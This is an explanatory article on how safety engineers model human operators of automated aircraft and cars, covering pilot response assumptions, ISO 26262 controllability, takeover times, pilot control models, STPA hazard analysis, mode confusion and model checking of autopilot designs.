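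A fast response does not help if the pilot chooses the wrong procedure. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) reviews a 2005 experiment in which Au sat qualified airline pilots in front of a poster of a flight deck and described the symptoms of five failures, including a runaway stabiliser. No single warning light identified any of the failures. The pilots had trouble working out the cause and picking the right checklist, and they left out steps or did them in the wrong order. A poster is a poor substitute for an aircraft, but the pilots also did not have the distraction of an active stick shaker.

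### What has changed since the accidents

A 2020 US law bars the FAA from certifying a new or amended airliner design unless the manufacturer has used realistic assumptions about pilot response times, based on test data, analysis or another technical method. The ban takes effect only once the FAA has issued regulations following an expert review of those assumptions. The law also requires manufacturers to include airline pilots of varying experience in operational evaluations.

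The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that took effect that September, is mostly about machines. It makes the safety criteria for different aircraft systems consistent and tightens the treatment of latent failures, which nobody notices when they happen. The FAA lists four NTSB recommendations that the rule addresses, all made between 1999 and 2014, and none of the seven from the 737 MAX report is among them. One of the four is relevant to assumptions about human response because it calls for guidance to ensure that manufacturers identify and justify the assumptions in their safety assessments. The amended regulation also requires aircraft systems to give crews the information they need to correct an unsafe condition "in a timely manner".

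Industry has written more specific advice, all of it voluntary. GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) describes a method to use alongside the functional hazard assessment, which usually starts with an equipment failure and checks whether the crew can manage it. GAMA's method starts with a crew error, such as turning the wrong knob or misreading a display, and works out its effects with and without the safeguards meant to catch it. If the error happens in normal conditions, its effect with those safeguards in place should be no worse than "major". GAMA sets no limit on how often errors may happen, because it accepts the regulators' position that no validated method can reliably predict their probability.

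GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) recommends three to five crews for each certification test in the simulator, with some pilots near the minimum hours for the aircraft and, where practical, some with more than 3,000 hours. It also recommends excluding test pilots who helped develop the design. This would be an improvement on testing the people who know the system best. But if one crew in ten would respond wrongly, five crews would all respond correctly 59% of the time, so a test of this size can easily miss a design that confuses a few pilots, although it can find one that confuses most of them.

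Under GAMA's method for analysing errors, analysts still assume a standard crew who are qualified, trained and medically fit and have had the required rest, but who will make mistakes. GAMA also advises training test participants enough beforehand that nobody can blame a problem on lack of training. That makes sense for finding faults in the design, but the participants have just practised with the equipment, unlike a pilot who has not had to think about it for years.

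### Controllability in cars

Carmakers formalise a similar judgement using ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazard on three scales. Severity runs up to S3, for life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure runs up to E4, for driving situations that take up more than a tenth of the time a car is in use. Controllability is the engineers' estimate of how many drivers, or other people on the road, could avoid the harm.

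Together the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the least demanding requirements to D for the most. With severity at S3 and exposure at E4, controllability alone decides the level:

| Controllability | Drivers or others who can usually avoid harm | ASIL with S3 and E4 |
|---|---|---|
| C0, controllable in general | practically everyone | none |
| C1, simply controllable | 99% or more | B |
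| C2, normally controllable | 90% to 99% | C |
| C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable | under 90% | D |

Power steering could fail by suddenly pulling a car to one side on a motorway. If the engineer thinks 99 drivers in 100 would keep the car in its lane, the steering has to meet level B. If she thinks only 85 would, it has to meet level D, two levels higher. The target for dangerous random hardware failures is then ten times stricter, at one in 100 million hours, and the requirements for designing and testing the software are also stricter. She can also legitimately lower the required level by limiting how hard the motor can pull, so that more drivers can resist it.

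The evidence for a controllability class can be weak. ISO 26262 accepts a test in which 20 out of 20 drivers cope as support for C2, which requires at least 90% of drivers to cope. But 20 successes show with 95% confidence only that at least about 85% can. Showing 90% would take 29 drivers without a failure, and showing the 99% needed for C1 would take 299. The standard acknowledges that a test of that size may not be feasible, which leaves engineers relying on judgement and experience with earlier cars.

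Like aircraft safety assessments, ISO 26262 assumes a particular kind of human operator. The assumed driver has a licence, isn't tired, obeys traffic law and is normally driving the car herself. If she gets used to the car steering itself and takes her hands off the wheel, an unwanted steering pull may be harder to control than the engineer assumed.

### Why the average takeover time is the wrong number

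Some cars drive themselves in limited conditions and ask the driver to take over when they reach those limits. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies of such handovers in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019). Drivers took an average of 2.7 seconds to intervene after the request or the start of the critical event. Averages for different groups of drivers ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds. Individual drivers' times vary more than these group averages.

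Drivers responded sooner when the situation was urgent, so the overall average partly depends on how much time the experimenters gave them. They were also faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and slower when holding a phone. Individual times varied more in groups with a slower average.

Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017) reports a simulator experiment in which 26 drivers resumed control from automation in non-urgent conditions. Drivers who had only been watching the road took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Half took under five seconds, so the median is a poor guide to how long the slowest drivers take.

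A safety claim depends on the slowest drivers. In an invented example, takeover times follow a typical skewed curve in which half the drivers respond within 2.5 seconds and the mean is 2.8. A car that gave 2.8 seconds' warning would leave about 40% of drivers too little time. It would have to give 4.7 seconds to cover 90% of them, the threshold for C2, and 8 seconds to cover 99%, the threshold for C1. An engineer who knew only the mean could not work out either of these longer warning times. Even 8 seconds might not be enough, because takeover time is usually measured to the driver's first steering or braking, which can come before she understands what is happening.

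### The case for a standard pilot

Regulators can't certify an aircraft separately for every pilot who might fly it. Assuming a standard pilot gives manufacturers a common target and makes their designs comparable. It also stops a manufacturer from justifying a design by assuming an unusually capable pilot. Assumptions of this kind have supported the certification of airliners for decades, during which flying became very safe.

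Some direct evidence suggests that crews usually do what manufacturers expect, at least in modern aircraft. Roelen and Wever, whose study Chandra and colleagues review, examined 476 accidents from 1990 to 2000 that involved system failures. The crew's response departed from the manufacturer's procedure in 25% of cases in the oldest aircraft but only 4% in the newest. The comparison leaves out failures that crews handled so well that no accident followed. It also counts pilots as wrong if they followed their airline's manual where it differed from the manufacturer's. Still, it suggests that better cockpits can make the assumed response more realistic.

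The assumption is probably safest for faults with one clear symptom and one trained response. In the 1970s, Hopf-Weichel and colleagues interviewed military pilots about emergencies and distinguished these faults from situations with ambiguous signs or several simultaneous malfunctions, where pilots have to evaluate possible procedures on the spot. Boeing's simulator test presented a simple emergency, whereas the false sensor reading produced an ambiguous one.

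A 1998 study of engine failures by the American and European aerospace industry associations, which Chandra and colleagues also describe, is harder to reconcile with the defence. Engines had become much more reliable over the previous 20 years, but accidents in which an engine malfunctioned and the crew responded inappropriately were as frequent per departure as before. In terms of the earlier autopilot example, *f* had fallen while *f* × *p* had stayed the same, so *p* must have risen. Pilots may have had less practice in handling failures because there were fewer of them, but they also no longer began their careers as flight engineers, a job that had made earlier pilots experts on engine trouble.

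## The operator as a controller

In flight, a pilot responds to what the aircraft has just done, and her control inputs affect what it does next. An error probability or an assumed response time leaves out this loop because it describes the pilot separately from her aircraft. Control engineers model the loop with equations that predict how she steers. Safety analysts also have a less mathematical method. They draw the loop as a diagram and work out which beliefs could lead her to do something dangerous.

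### Steering to suit the machine

Pilots steer different aircraft differently, which makes it hard to write one equation for all of them. McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, approach the problem through a simple tracking task. A display shows the error, which is the gap between where the machine is and where it should be. The target wanders unpredictably, and the operator tries to keep the error at zero by pressing on a stiff stick. The experimenters vary what the stick does:

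| What the stick sets | What the operator's stick signal resembled | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's position | the accumulated error | 0.18 s |
| Its speed | the error itself | 0.14 s |
| Its speed, in a machine that runs away if left alone | the error itself | 0.07 s |
| Its acceleration | how fast the error was changing | 0.43 s |

A non-pilot with little training did the position task, and a professional instructor pilot did the rest.

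The operator's stick signals differ a lot between machines, but the results are much the same because she makes up for what each machine lacks. If the stick sets acceleration and she responds to how fast the error is changing, the machine closes the gap at a speed proportional to the error a moment earlier. The same happens if the stick sets position and she responds to the accumulated error. The runaway machine fits this pattern only approximately, and only when the movements are quick.

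McRuer's crossover model describes the person and the machine together. If the error swings back and forth at a frequency ω, in radians per second, their combined response is roughly

ω_c · e^(−jωτ) / (jω)

where j is the square root of −1 and τ is the delay in seconds. The crossover frequency, ω_c, is the frequency at which the response is exactly as large as the error. It also measures how vigorously the pair corrects: with ω_c = 4, a one-degree error makes the aircraft come back at four degrees per second.

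In *Research on Human Controller Characteristics*, a review of the field for NASA, Sadoff (1966) reports that the formula is fairly accurate in the range around the crossover frequency, which matters most for stability. The formula leaves out the operator's irregularities, which engineers call the remnant. These grow as the task gets harder.

McRuer and Krendel mention that adjusting to a difficult machine also causes stress, takes concentration and reduces the operator's ability to cope with the unexpected. Sadoff adds that pilots' opinions of an aircraft depend strongly on how much they have to anticipate its movements.

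### When the machine suddenly changes

A correction works because it opposes the error. If it arrives half a cycle late, it pushes in the same direction as the error and increases it. Engineers measure this lag in degrees, with 360° to a full cycle. The loop is stable only if the total lag at the crossover frequency is less than 180°, and the phase margin is the difference between that lag and 180°.

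Suppose a pilot flies with ω_c = 4 radians per second and a delay of 0.2 seconds. The 1/(jω) part of the formula always contributes 90° of lag. The delay contributes ω_c × τ = 0.8 radians, or about 46°:

phase margin = 180° − 90° − 46° = 44°

Now a fault makes the aircraft twice as sensitive to the stick, and she goes on steering as before. The crossover frequency doubles to 8 rad/s, so the delay contributes 92° and the phase margin falls to −2°, which makes the loop unstable. The aircraft swings back and forth about once every 0.8 seconds, and her corrections keep the swings going. The swings take about ten seconds to double in size, so the instability might not look serious at first. If the fault had tripled the sensitivity, the swings would double in about half a second.

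Engineers call this a pilot-induced oscillation, even though the pilot in this example is steering exactly as she did a moment earlier, when it worked. She can stop the oscillation by halving her stick movements, which brings ω_c back to 4, or by letting go of the stick.

Whether she gets into trouble therefore depends on how quickly she readjusts. In experiments that Sadoff reviews, operators adapted to simple changes, such as a jump in sensitivity, in 0.4 to 0.8 seconds. The error returned to its usual level one to three seconds after the change. Operators took significantly longer if the machine also began to respond in the opposite direction. These times are much shorter than the 8 to 11 seconds Cardosi and colleagues give for cockpit alerts, but the operators were already steering and watching the error and did not have to choose a procedure.

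Sadoff also describes a model of how the operator responds during the change. The operator steers in the old way until she notices the change, then reduces the error with a short burst of different, more abrupt control, and finally settles into steering that suits the new machine.

The period before a pilot notices a change in the aircraft can be dangerous. NASA researchers used a moving simulator to study the sudden failure of a pitch damper, an automatic device that suppresses up-and-down swings of the nose. The combination of pilot and aircraft became unstable immediately. The researchers then predicted how much the pilot would destabilise the aircraft, and how fast the motion would grow, if she kept steering as she had before the failure. Their predictions agreed fairly well with the results, which included a real flight in which the pilot lost control completely. A fixed-human model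 was roughly right for these first moments because the pilot had not yet had time to adapt.

Whether a simulator moves can affect the margin. In experiments by Meiry, also covered in Sadoff's review, letting operators feel the motion cut their delay from about 0.2 to 0.1 seconds. In the example above, a pilot with a 0.1-second delay would still have a margin of 44° after the sensitivity doubled. A test in a simulator that doesn't move could therefore show an oscillation that the same pilot would avoid in the air.

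McRuer and Krendel say that models of this kind work best when the machine's characteristics stay constant and the operator has practised extensively. Pilots who mostly monitor an autopilot may not have had enough practice. Bainbridge wrote that gain and timing deteriorate without use, and these determine ω_c and τ in this model. If lack of practice lengthened the pilot's delay to 0.3 seconds, her margin would be only 21° even before anything went wrong. An engineer can use the model to calculate the effect of lost skill, but needs other evidence for how quickly pilots lose it.

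### What the pilot believes

While the autopilot is flying, the pilot has no error to correct by hand. Whether she steps in depends on what she thinks the automation is doing.

Leveson and Thomas's (2018) handbook on hazard analysis describes a 2012 landing in Moscow in which such a belief was wrong. A Tupolev airliner touched down so softly in a crosswind that the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. Without that signal, the thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust to slow the aircraft, would not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual, so they increased engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft sped up and eventually hit a highway embankment.

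Leveson and Thomas use the accident to show how an aircraft can crash without any component failing. Their method for finding such accidents in advance is systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which has four steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent, such as deaths, and which states of the system could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards.
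3. For each command, identify the circumstances in which it would be dangerous. These are the unsafe control actions.
4. Work out why a person or computer might act that way, or why a safe command might not take effect. The answers are the causal scenarios.

Every controller in the diagram has a process model, which is its information about the state of whatever it controls. A computer's process model may be a set of variables, and a person's is a mental model. Feedback keeps the process model up to date, so even a well-trained pilot can give a dangerous command when feedback is missing or late.

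An analyst can begin before anyone has a detailed design. Suppose an airliner's crew must take over if the automatic brakes malfunction. They need feedback about brake faults to know when to do this. If the diagram has no arrow for that feedback, the analyst has already found a problem.

The arrow from the pilot to the brakes means only that she can command them. Leveson and Thomas warn readers not to infer that she will, or that the brakes will respond. In its assessment of MCAS, Boeing assumed that the pilot would respond. An analyst using STPA would treat that response as a control action and look for reasons it might not happen.

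### A car that parks itself

*A systems-theoretic approach to analyze human-automation interactions* (Thomas, 2018) describes how researchers from General Motors and MIT applied the method to automated parking. They compared several designs. The simplest automated design only steers, others also brake or change gear, and the most advanced also detects obstacles and responds to them. Drivers get no special training for any of these designs.

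STPA has four types of unsafe control action. The first example in this table comes from the study, and the others are illustrations:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not giving a command that safety requires | The driver does not brake when the car is parking itself and fails to react to an obstacle |
| Giving a command that is unsafe | The driver presses the accelerator while the car is reversing towards a wall |
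| Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The driver brakes too late to stop before the obstacle |
| Stopping it too soon or continuing too long | The driver releases the brake while the car is still rolling towards the obstacle |

Stopping the analysis at "driver error" for all four would give the designer nothing to change. Phillips, Rezvani and Rutten (2021) point out in *Modelling Driver Decisions to Improve Port Traffic Management During Critical Situations* that the handbook offers little guidance on modelling what people perceive and how they act. Several of Leveson's students at MIT have tried to provide this guidance.

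Thornberry's 2014 thesis, *Extending the human controller methodology in Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, added two categories of cause. The first is that a person fails to detect feedback or misinterprets it. The second is "inappropriate affordance", where an affordance is an opportunity for action that the surroundings offer. An example would be a button within easy reach that the pilot should not press at that moment. Thornberry used these categories to rework an earlier analysis of a proposed air traffic manoeuvre, and found further causes and new ways in which particular control actions could be unsafe.

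France (2017), in *Engineering for humans*, developed an extension that other analysts have taken up. As Phillips and colleagues summarise it, the analyst asks three questions about the person:

- How did she choose which action to perform?
- What does she know or believe about the system?
- How did she come to believe it?

The question about the operator's choice covers her goals, which may differ from the designer's, and whether she was acting from habit, following a rule or reasoning something out. It also covers time pressure and fatigue. The analyst considers what she believes about the system's current state, its behaviour and its environment. To explain where those beliefs came from, the analyst looks at which information stands out, what she expects to see and how much effort it takes to check.

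The parking study first lists what the driver needs to know to brake in time: whether the parking system is on, whether it is responding properly, and whether an obstacle is in the car's path. She could be wrong about any of these. She might think the system is on when it is off, which is a mistake about its state. She might know it is on but wrongly expect it to brake, which is a mistake about its behaviour. Or she might see a post behind the car without realising that the car is heading for it, which is a mistake about the environment.

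They then traced each mistake back to a cause. In one scenario, the system is steering when the driver briefly grabs the wheel, which turns the system off. She does not notice and still thinks the car will steer itself, so nobody is steering.

The designer could now make the car give an unmistakable signal when the system switches off, or keep the system on after a brief touch on the wheel. Each change could create new problems, so the analyst would repeat the steps. For example, if a brief touch leaves the system on, a driver who grabs the wheel to avoid a child must still be able to override it at once.

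### Truck drivers who ignore the signs

Phillips and colleagues applied France's questions to a less technical problem in a Dutch port. When a container terminal closes, trucks waiting outside can block the road to other terminals. Port managers put up signs directing drivers to a holding area, but many drivers ignore them.

The researchers identified 92 unsafe control actions by drivers, police, traffic controllers and others, and more than 400 scenarios that could explain them. A driver might miss the sign, think she can get in before the terminal closes, or hear from other drivers that the diversion is optional. The researchers then designed a set of 29 measures that they expected to address all the scenarios.

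Phillips and colleagues were still dissatisfied with how STPA represents people. In the standard STPA diagram, a controller receives feedback, updates a model and selects an action. They argue that people often learn what works by trial and error, and that what they notice depends on what they are trying to do. When they reconsidered the truck drivers this way, they found behaviour that the original scenarios had not made clear. A driver might go to the closed terminal to check whether it is really shut, especially if the signs have been wrong before. She might also try to persuade the terminal's managers to let her in first when it reopens.

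This account of why someone would ignore a sign is persuasive, but at that stage it was still the researchers' own, based on port documents and three interviews with two representatives of the port's management. They planned to later interview the people who make the decisions. Without evidence from the drivers, the 400 scenarios are plausible guesses, and some may never happen.

### Does STPA find more?

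Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison with older methods, analysts using STPA found all the causes of accidents that the older methods found, and many more. In the later *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson is more cautious about how STPA compares with one important alternative, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). In a HAZOP, a team goes through a plant's design looking for deviations, such as "no flow" in a pipe, and works out what each could cause. Leveson says that researchers have made very few scientific comparisons between the two methods, and that many of those compared experienced HAZOP teams with STPA beginners, often on very simple systems.

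She considers a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues the most scientific so far. It involved a carbon dioxide removal unit in a fertiliser plant. Before the plant started up, an expert HAZOP team produced 436 safety actions but missed the need to cut off a supply of seal gas when another part of the plant tripped. This omission contributed to a hydrogen fire.

A separate STPA team then analysed the same unit without knowing about the fire, using only information available before the plant opened. It had fewer than half as many people as the HAZOP team and less than half the time, but it identified the causes of the incident and the necessary corrections. It also analysed the relationship between operators and automation better. The HAZOP team had not adequately considered, for instance, operators' mistaken assumptions about the automation, automatic functions that behave the same way in all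 but one case, or designers' untested assumptions about what operators would do.

The result favours STPA, but it comes from one plant and one team for each method. The researchers also chose a plant where the HAZOP had already missed something important, so STPA could not have done worse on that incident. A fairer test would have both teams analyse a group of new plants and then wait to see what went wrong. It would also count the scenarios that turned out to be unimportant, since a longer list takes more work to deal with. Leveson, who originated STPA, agrees that more comparisons are needed, including of costs and the performance of trained analysts.

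### Scenarios without probabilities

An analyst using STPA can show that a driver might wrongly think the parking system is on, but not how often this will happen. Leveson and Thomas deliberately leave out probabilities. They argue that calculating them requires events to follow a stable statistical pattern, and that human behaviour and software don't follow one. Leveson instead judges risk by how well the controls can keep the system within safe limits.

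This avoids false precision, but STPA alone cannot supply the numbers that a reactor's risk assessment or a car's controllability rating requires. Analysts can rank scenarios by how serious the loss would be, but this doesn't help them choose between a likely scenario and a remote one if both could kill someone.

The two approaches could complement each other. In the American simulator study of reactor crews, STPA might have helped the teams that misjudged the hardest task foresee how it would unfold before they estimated a probability, but it would not have shown how many crews would fail.

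The results also depend on who does the analysis. Harrington (2025), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, warns that analysts without much training in human factors may miss critical interactions between people and technology. Such training is uncommon among engineers, and Harrington counts only 15 American universities with a registered undergraduate programme in the subject. To help, she proposes templates that prompt analysts with findings from human factors research.

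The templates also extend France's approach to managers and organisations, whose decisions shape what operators can do. Harrington describes a 2017 accident at a Tennessee hospital in which a nurse gave a patient the wrong drug and the patient died. The nurse's unit was badly understaffed, and she was filling in wherever the hospital needed her, so she had less experience of the radiology unit's work than a specialist. An analyst who looked only at the nurse and the medication cabinet would miss the staffing decisions. Harrington tried her templates on the American system for monitoring over-the-counter diagnostic tests. Leveson supervised Harrington's, Thornberry's and France's work, so it would be useful to see how well these extensions work for analysts outside the group.

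STPA is also limited in how it handles time. A crossover model predicts what happens from one moment to the next, but analysts cannot run an STPA control structure as a simulation. Researchers do have formal models that they can run to check an interface for confusing modes. France's question about how a person came to believe something gives analysts a reason to consider past experience. For the parking car, they might write that the driver does not check for obstacles because the car has always stopped before. This scenario is reasonable, and it describes the kind of adaptation that a fixed-human model leaves out.

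However, analysts cannot use the method to predict whether the driver will stop checking after ten successful manoeuvres or a thousand, or how much one near miss would change her trust in the automation. They can record the assumption that she will keep checking and have someone monitor whether it holds once the car is on sale. To predict when it will stop being true, they need data on how drivers' trust changes with experience.

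## Automation surprise and mode confusion

An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect. For example, a driver who switches off her car's automated parking without noticing will be surprised when the car stops parking itself. A common cause is mode confusion, in which the operator believes the system is in a different mode from the one it is actually in. A mode is a setting that determines what the system does and how it responds to the controls. Most of the research concerns airliners, whose autopilots have many modes and can switch between them without a command from the pilot.

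### How a surprise develops

Suppose a pilot sets the autopilot of a Boeing 737-300 to climb at a certain rate, using a mode called Vertical Speed. The climb is too steep, so the aircraft slows down. To protect the airspeed, the autopilot switches to a different mode, Level Change, without any action by the pilot, and the climb rate changes sharply. A few letters change on the display, but the pilot doesn't notice. She still expects the rate she set, and finds out about the switch when the aircraft does something else.

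Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, conclude that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, the pilot's mental model of it has gaps, and she gets weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Crews generally discover that the automation isn't doing what they expected from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from their displays. They notice when it flies through the altitude where it should have levelled off, or past the point where it should have started down, which may leave little time to recover.

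Early research on mode errors dealt with devices like word processors, which did nothing until the user acted. An autopilot also changes mode on its own when the aircraft reaches a target or leaves a safe range, and the same control can have different effects at different moments. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, give the example of an Airbus that crashed at Bangalore in 1990. It had entered a mode called Open Descent, in which the engines go to idle and the autopilot controls speed through pitch. One of three ways to enter this mode was to dial in a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude already set. Sarter and Woods think the pilot did this without realising the aircraft was that close. The crew did not discover what had happened until ten seconds before impact, which was too late to recover with the engines at idle.

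A mode change that fails to happen can be just as dangerous. In 1983, Korean Air Lines flight 007 strayed into Soviet airspace, where a fighter shot it down. As Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) explains, the autopilot would switch from a constant heading to the programmed track only within 7.5 miles of that track. The aircraft never came that close. The crew had selected the right mode and probably never realised that it had not taken effect.

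Pilots could not have learned every condition for a mode change from their manuals. A NASA study of another airliner, the MD-11, found 289 rules for switching between vertical modes, according to Aviation Today. The pilots' training material documented fewer than half of them.

### What pilots knew and what they missed

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, asking for examples of surprises from the flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft along a programmed route. The 135 who replied gave 28 reports of mode changes that nobody had commanded, and 38 about how the computer calculates climbs and descents. In one case, air traffic control had told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew had not entered the new altitude. When the aircraft reached the displayed start of its descent, it stayed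 level and slowed from 280 knots to 190. The crew then started the descent themselves, and the computer used a rate of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path. The descent set off an alert at air traffic control.

A survey shows what pilots remember, so Sarter and Woods also tested 20 pilots on an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had airline experience on the 737-300 and six were finishing their training. The experimenters built awkward events into the flight and asked questions along the way:

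| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How would you abort a takeoff at 40 knots? | 16 of 20 left out disconnecting the autothrottle, which would push the throttles forward again |
| Which two autothrottle indications will appear during takeoff? | 5 of 20 named both |
| How do you leave approach mode once it has locked on to the runway's signals? | 7 of 20 knew no method |
| What happens if you set too steep a climb in Vertical Speed mode? | 5 of the 14 experienced pilots and all 6 trainees did not know |

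Most pilots had no difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. The gaps showed up in rare, urgent situations, so years of ordinary flights might never reveal them. Three of the 16 who forgot the autothrottle remembered it when the experimenters asked about it directly, which suggests they knew about it but could not apply that knowledge at the right moment.

Most of these questions tested what pilots could explain, and a pilot who cannot name an indication may still react correctly to the aircraft. In one event, though, the experimenters tested pilots' reactions by cutting off the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The related markings vanished from the main display, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at the display. The experimenters did not time the delays precisely.

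Flight Safety Foundation (2008) reports Boeing research in which pilots missed 30% to 40% of the mode changes shown on the main display, although a green box briefly highlights each one. Mumaw (2000), in *What's it doing now?*, describes a study by Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois that sought to explain such lapses. Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a simulator while equipment tracked their eyes, and at three points the experimenters falsified the mode display to see whether the pilots would notice. The pilots looked at basic readings such as speed and altitude far more than at the modes, and they often missed automatic changes. Sometimes they looked at the new mode without working out what it meant for the aircraft, a problem that a brighter green box would not solve.

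### Whose failing is it?

In *Models of Automation Surprise*, De Boer and Dekker (2017) surveyed 200 airline pilots, recruited largely through the Dutch pilots' association, and estimated that each has about three automation surprises a year. In 90% of cases the aircraft did not end up in an undesired state, and only one case resulted in damage to an aircraft. They expect a pilot to have a surprise serious enough to report about once every three years.

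They used the survey to compare two explanations of automation surprise. Parasuraman and Manzey's model attributes it to a failing in the individual pilot, who comes to trust reliable automation too much and check it too little. Rankin, Woltjer and Field instead describe surprise as an ordinary part of making sense of a situation. A pilot always interprets what she sees in the light of what she expects, and she is surprised when the two stop fitting and she has to find another interpretation. The first explanation implies that airlines should teach pilots to resist over-trust. The second implies that airlines should train crews with ambiguous and conflicting information, and that designers should make the automation easier to understand.

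De Boer and Dekker derived three tests from these models and concluded that sense-making passed all of them:

- Over-trust predicts that a surprise will sharply reduce a pilot's trust. But 59% reported no change, and only 9% reported a large drop.
- Over-trust predicts that a colleague or an alarm will usually have to point out the problem. But 89% said they noticed it themselves.
- Over-trust predicts that pilots will blame too much trust or poor awareness of the situation. More of them blamed a system malfunction, a wrong input or a lack of knowledge.

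These tests are weaker than they look. The survey asked pilots to recall a surprise, so it could not include any that nobody noticed. Pilots most often blamed a system malfunction, which they gave as a cause of 63% of the events. De Boer and Dekker count this as evidence of misunderstanding because aircraft systems are so reliable, but the pilots did not say that. The percentages also have different bases. The 63% is a share of the 180 events, but the 12% for too much trust is a share of the 315 causes pilots gave. Too much trust was mentioned 38 times, which is 21% of events. If the 19% for lack of knowledge is also a share of events, pilots blamed it about as often as too much trust.

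The two explanations are also compatible. A pilot can stop checking a mode display because it has always been right, and then go through the process of reinterpretation that Rankin and colleagues describe. Sarter and Woods (2000) say in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* that a lack of mode awareness is not simply a pilot problem. The simulator results support them, because a step left out by 16 of 20 pilots is more likely to reflect the design or the training than the pilots' character.

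### An altitude bust as a state machine

*Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises* (Rushby, 2002) shows how a designer can search for surprises before pilots encounter them. Rushby describes both the autopilot and the pilot's mental model of it as state machines, which list the possible states and the events that lead from one to another. A program called a model checker then searches every possible sequence of events for one after which the two no longer match.

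His example is an "altitude bust" in an MD-88 airliner, which climbs straight through the altitude where its crew expects it to level off. In a simplified version, the autopilot has three modes. Vertical Speed climbs at the rate the pilot sets with a wheel, Capture eases the aircraft into level flight as it approaches the target altitude, and Hold keeps it there. Capture can start only if it is "armed". Four rules govern the changes:

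- Dialling in a target altitude arms capture.
- When the aircraft gets near the target with capture armed, the autopilot enters Capture mode and capture is no longer armed.
- When the aircraft reaches the target in Capture mode, the autopilot enters Hold mode.
- Turning the wheel in Capture mode returns the autopilot to Vertical Speed mode.

The pilot has a simpler model. Once she has dialled in an altitude, she expects the aircraft to level off there, and she thinks the wheel affects only how fast it arrives. The two models start to diverge when she turns the wheel:

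| Event | Autopilot mode | Capture armed? | What the pilot expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft is climbing, with no target set | Vertical Speed | No | It will keep climbing |
| She dials in 5,000 feet | Vertical Speed | Yes | It will level off at 5,000 |
| Aircraft gets near 5,000 feet | Capture | No | It will level off at 5,000 |
| She turns the wheel to climb more gently | Vertical Speed | No | It will level off at 5,000 |
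| Aircraft reaches 5,000 feet | Vertical Speed | No | It should level off, but it keeps climbing |

To automate the search, the analyst writes down a condition for agreement. Whenever the pilot expects the aircraft to level off, the autopilot must be in Capture or Hold mode, or have capture armed. There are three modes, capture is either armed or not, and the pilot either expects to level off or doesn't, so there are at most 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. The checker starts from the initial combination, applies every event that could happen next, and repeats this for each new combination until it finds no more. After three events, it reaches a combination that breaks the condition and prints the path that led there.

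The pilot acts sensibly on this path. She is climbing fast towards her target, so she uses the wheel to slow the climb, which cancels the capture. A designer could fix this by making the wheel re-arm capture. But the aircraft would already be near the target, so the autopilot might go straight back into Capture mode, and the wheel would seem to do nothing. The analyst can rerun the checker on the new design, with a condition that the wheel must change the climb rate.

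The altitude dial can cause a similar problem. In another analysis, Rushby explains that turning the dial in Change Level mode sets a new target altitude. In Vertical Speed mode, the new altitude limits the climb only if the aircraft has not yet reached it. A pilot who dials in an altitude she has just passed therefore removes the limit.

Many pilots cannot explain automation surprises. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, described several to 89 airline pilots. In one, a climbing aircraft is about to capture its assigned altitude when the controller assigns a lower one, which it has already passed. The pilot enters the new altitude, but the aircraft keeps climbing without levelling off. For this event, 49% of the pilots gave only acceptable explanations and 42% gave none. When an aircraft turned too late to line up with the runway,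 83% gave only acceptable explanations, perhaps because a pilot flying by hand can make the same mistake. Only 21% did so when a programmed descent, which depends on calculations pilots cannot see, missed its altitude restrictions.

Experience made no measurable difference to these scores, although the captains averaged about 9,400 hours in automated aircraft and the first officers about 2,100. Some of the events may not have applied to the aircraft type each pilot was flying at the time. In the Los Angeles simulation, experienced pilots did better than trainees on some tasks, so pilots evidently learn something from practice. But Sarter and Woods point out that poor feedback makes it hard to learn from experience. A pilot who never finds out why the aircraft kept climbing has no reason to correct her mental model. Mauro and colleagues recommend teaching four things about each mode: what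 it controls, what data it uses, what its target is, and what it does when it reaches or misses that target.

### What model checking assumes about the pilot

*Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (Degani and Heymann, 2002) uses a similar comparison to check whether a display and a manual give the operator enough information. The method can find states in which the operator is wrong about the machine's mode, mode changes that she does not know she can trigger, and mode changes that she expects but the machine does not offer. Six of the 20 pilots in the Los Angeles simulation expected a mode change of this last kind, because they thought that pressing the approach button again would turn approach mode off.

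For any of these comparisons, an analyst has to write down the operator's mental model, which can come from training material, interviews or the opinion of human factors experts. If a model based on a manual differs from how the automation behaves, the difference could surprise everyone who learned from that manual, although the model does not describe any particular pilot. A checker will miss a surprise that depends on a belief missing from the model, and it does not estimate how often any surprise will happen.

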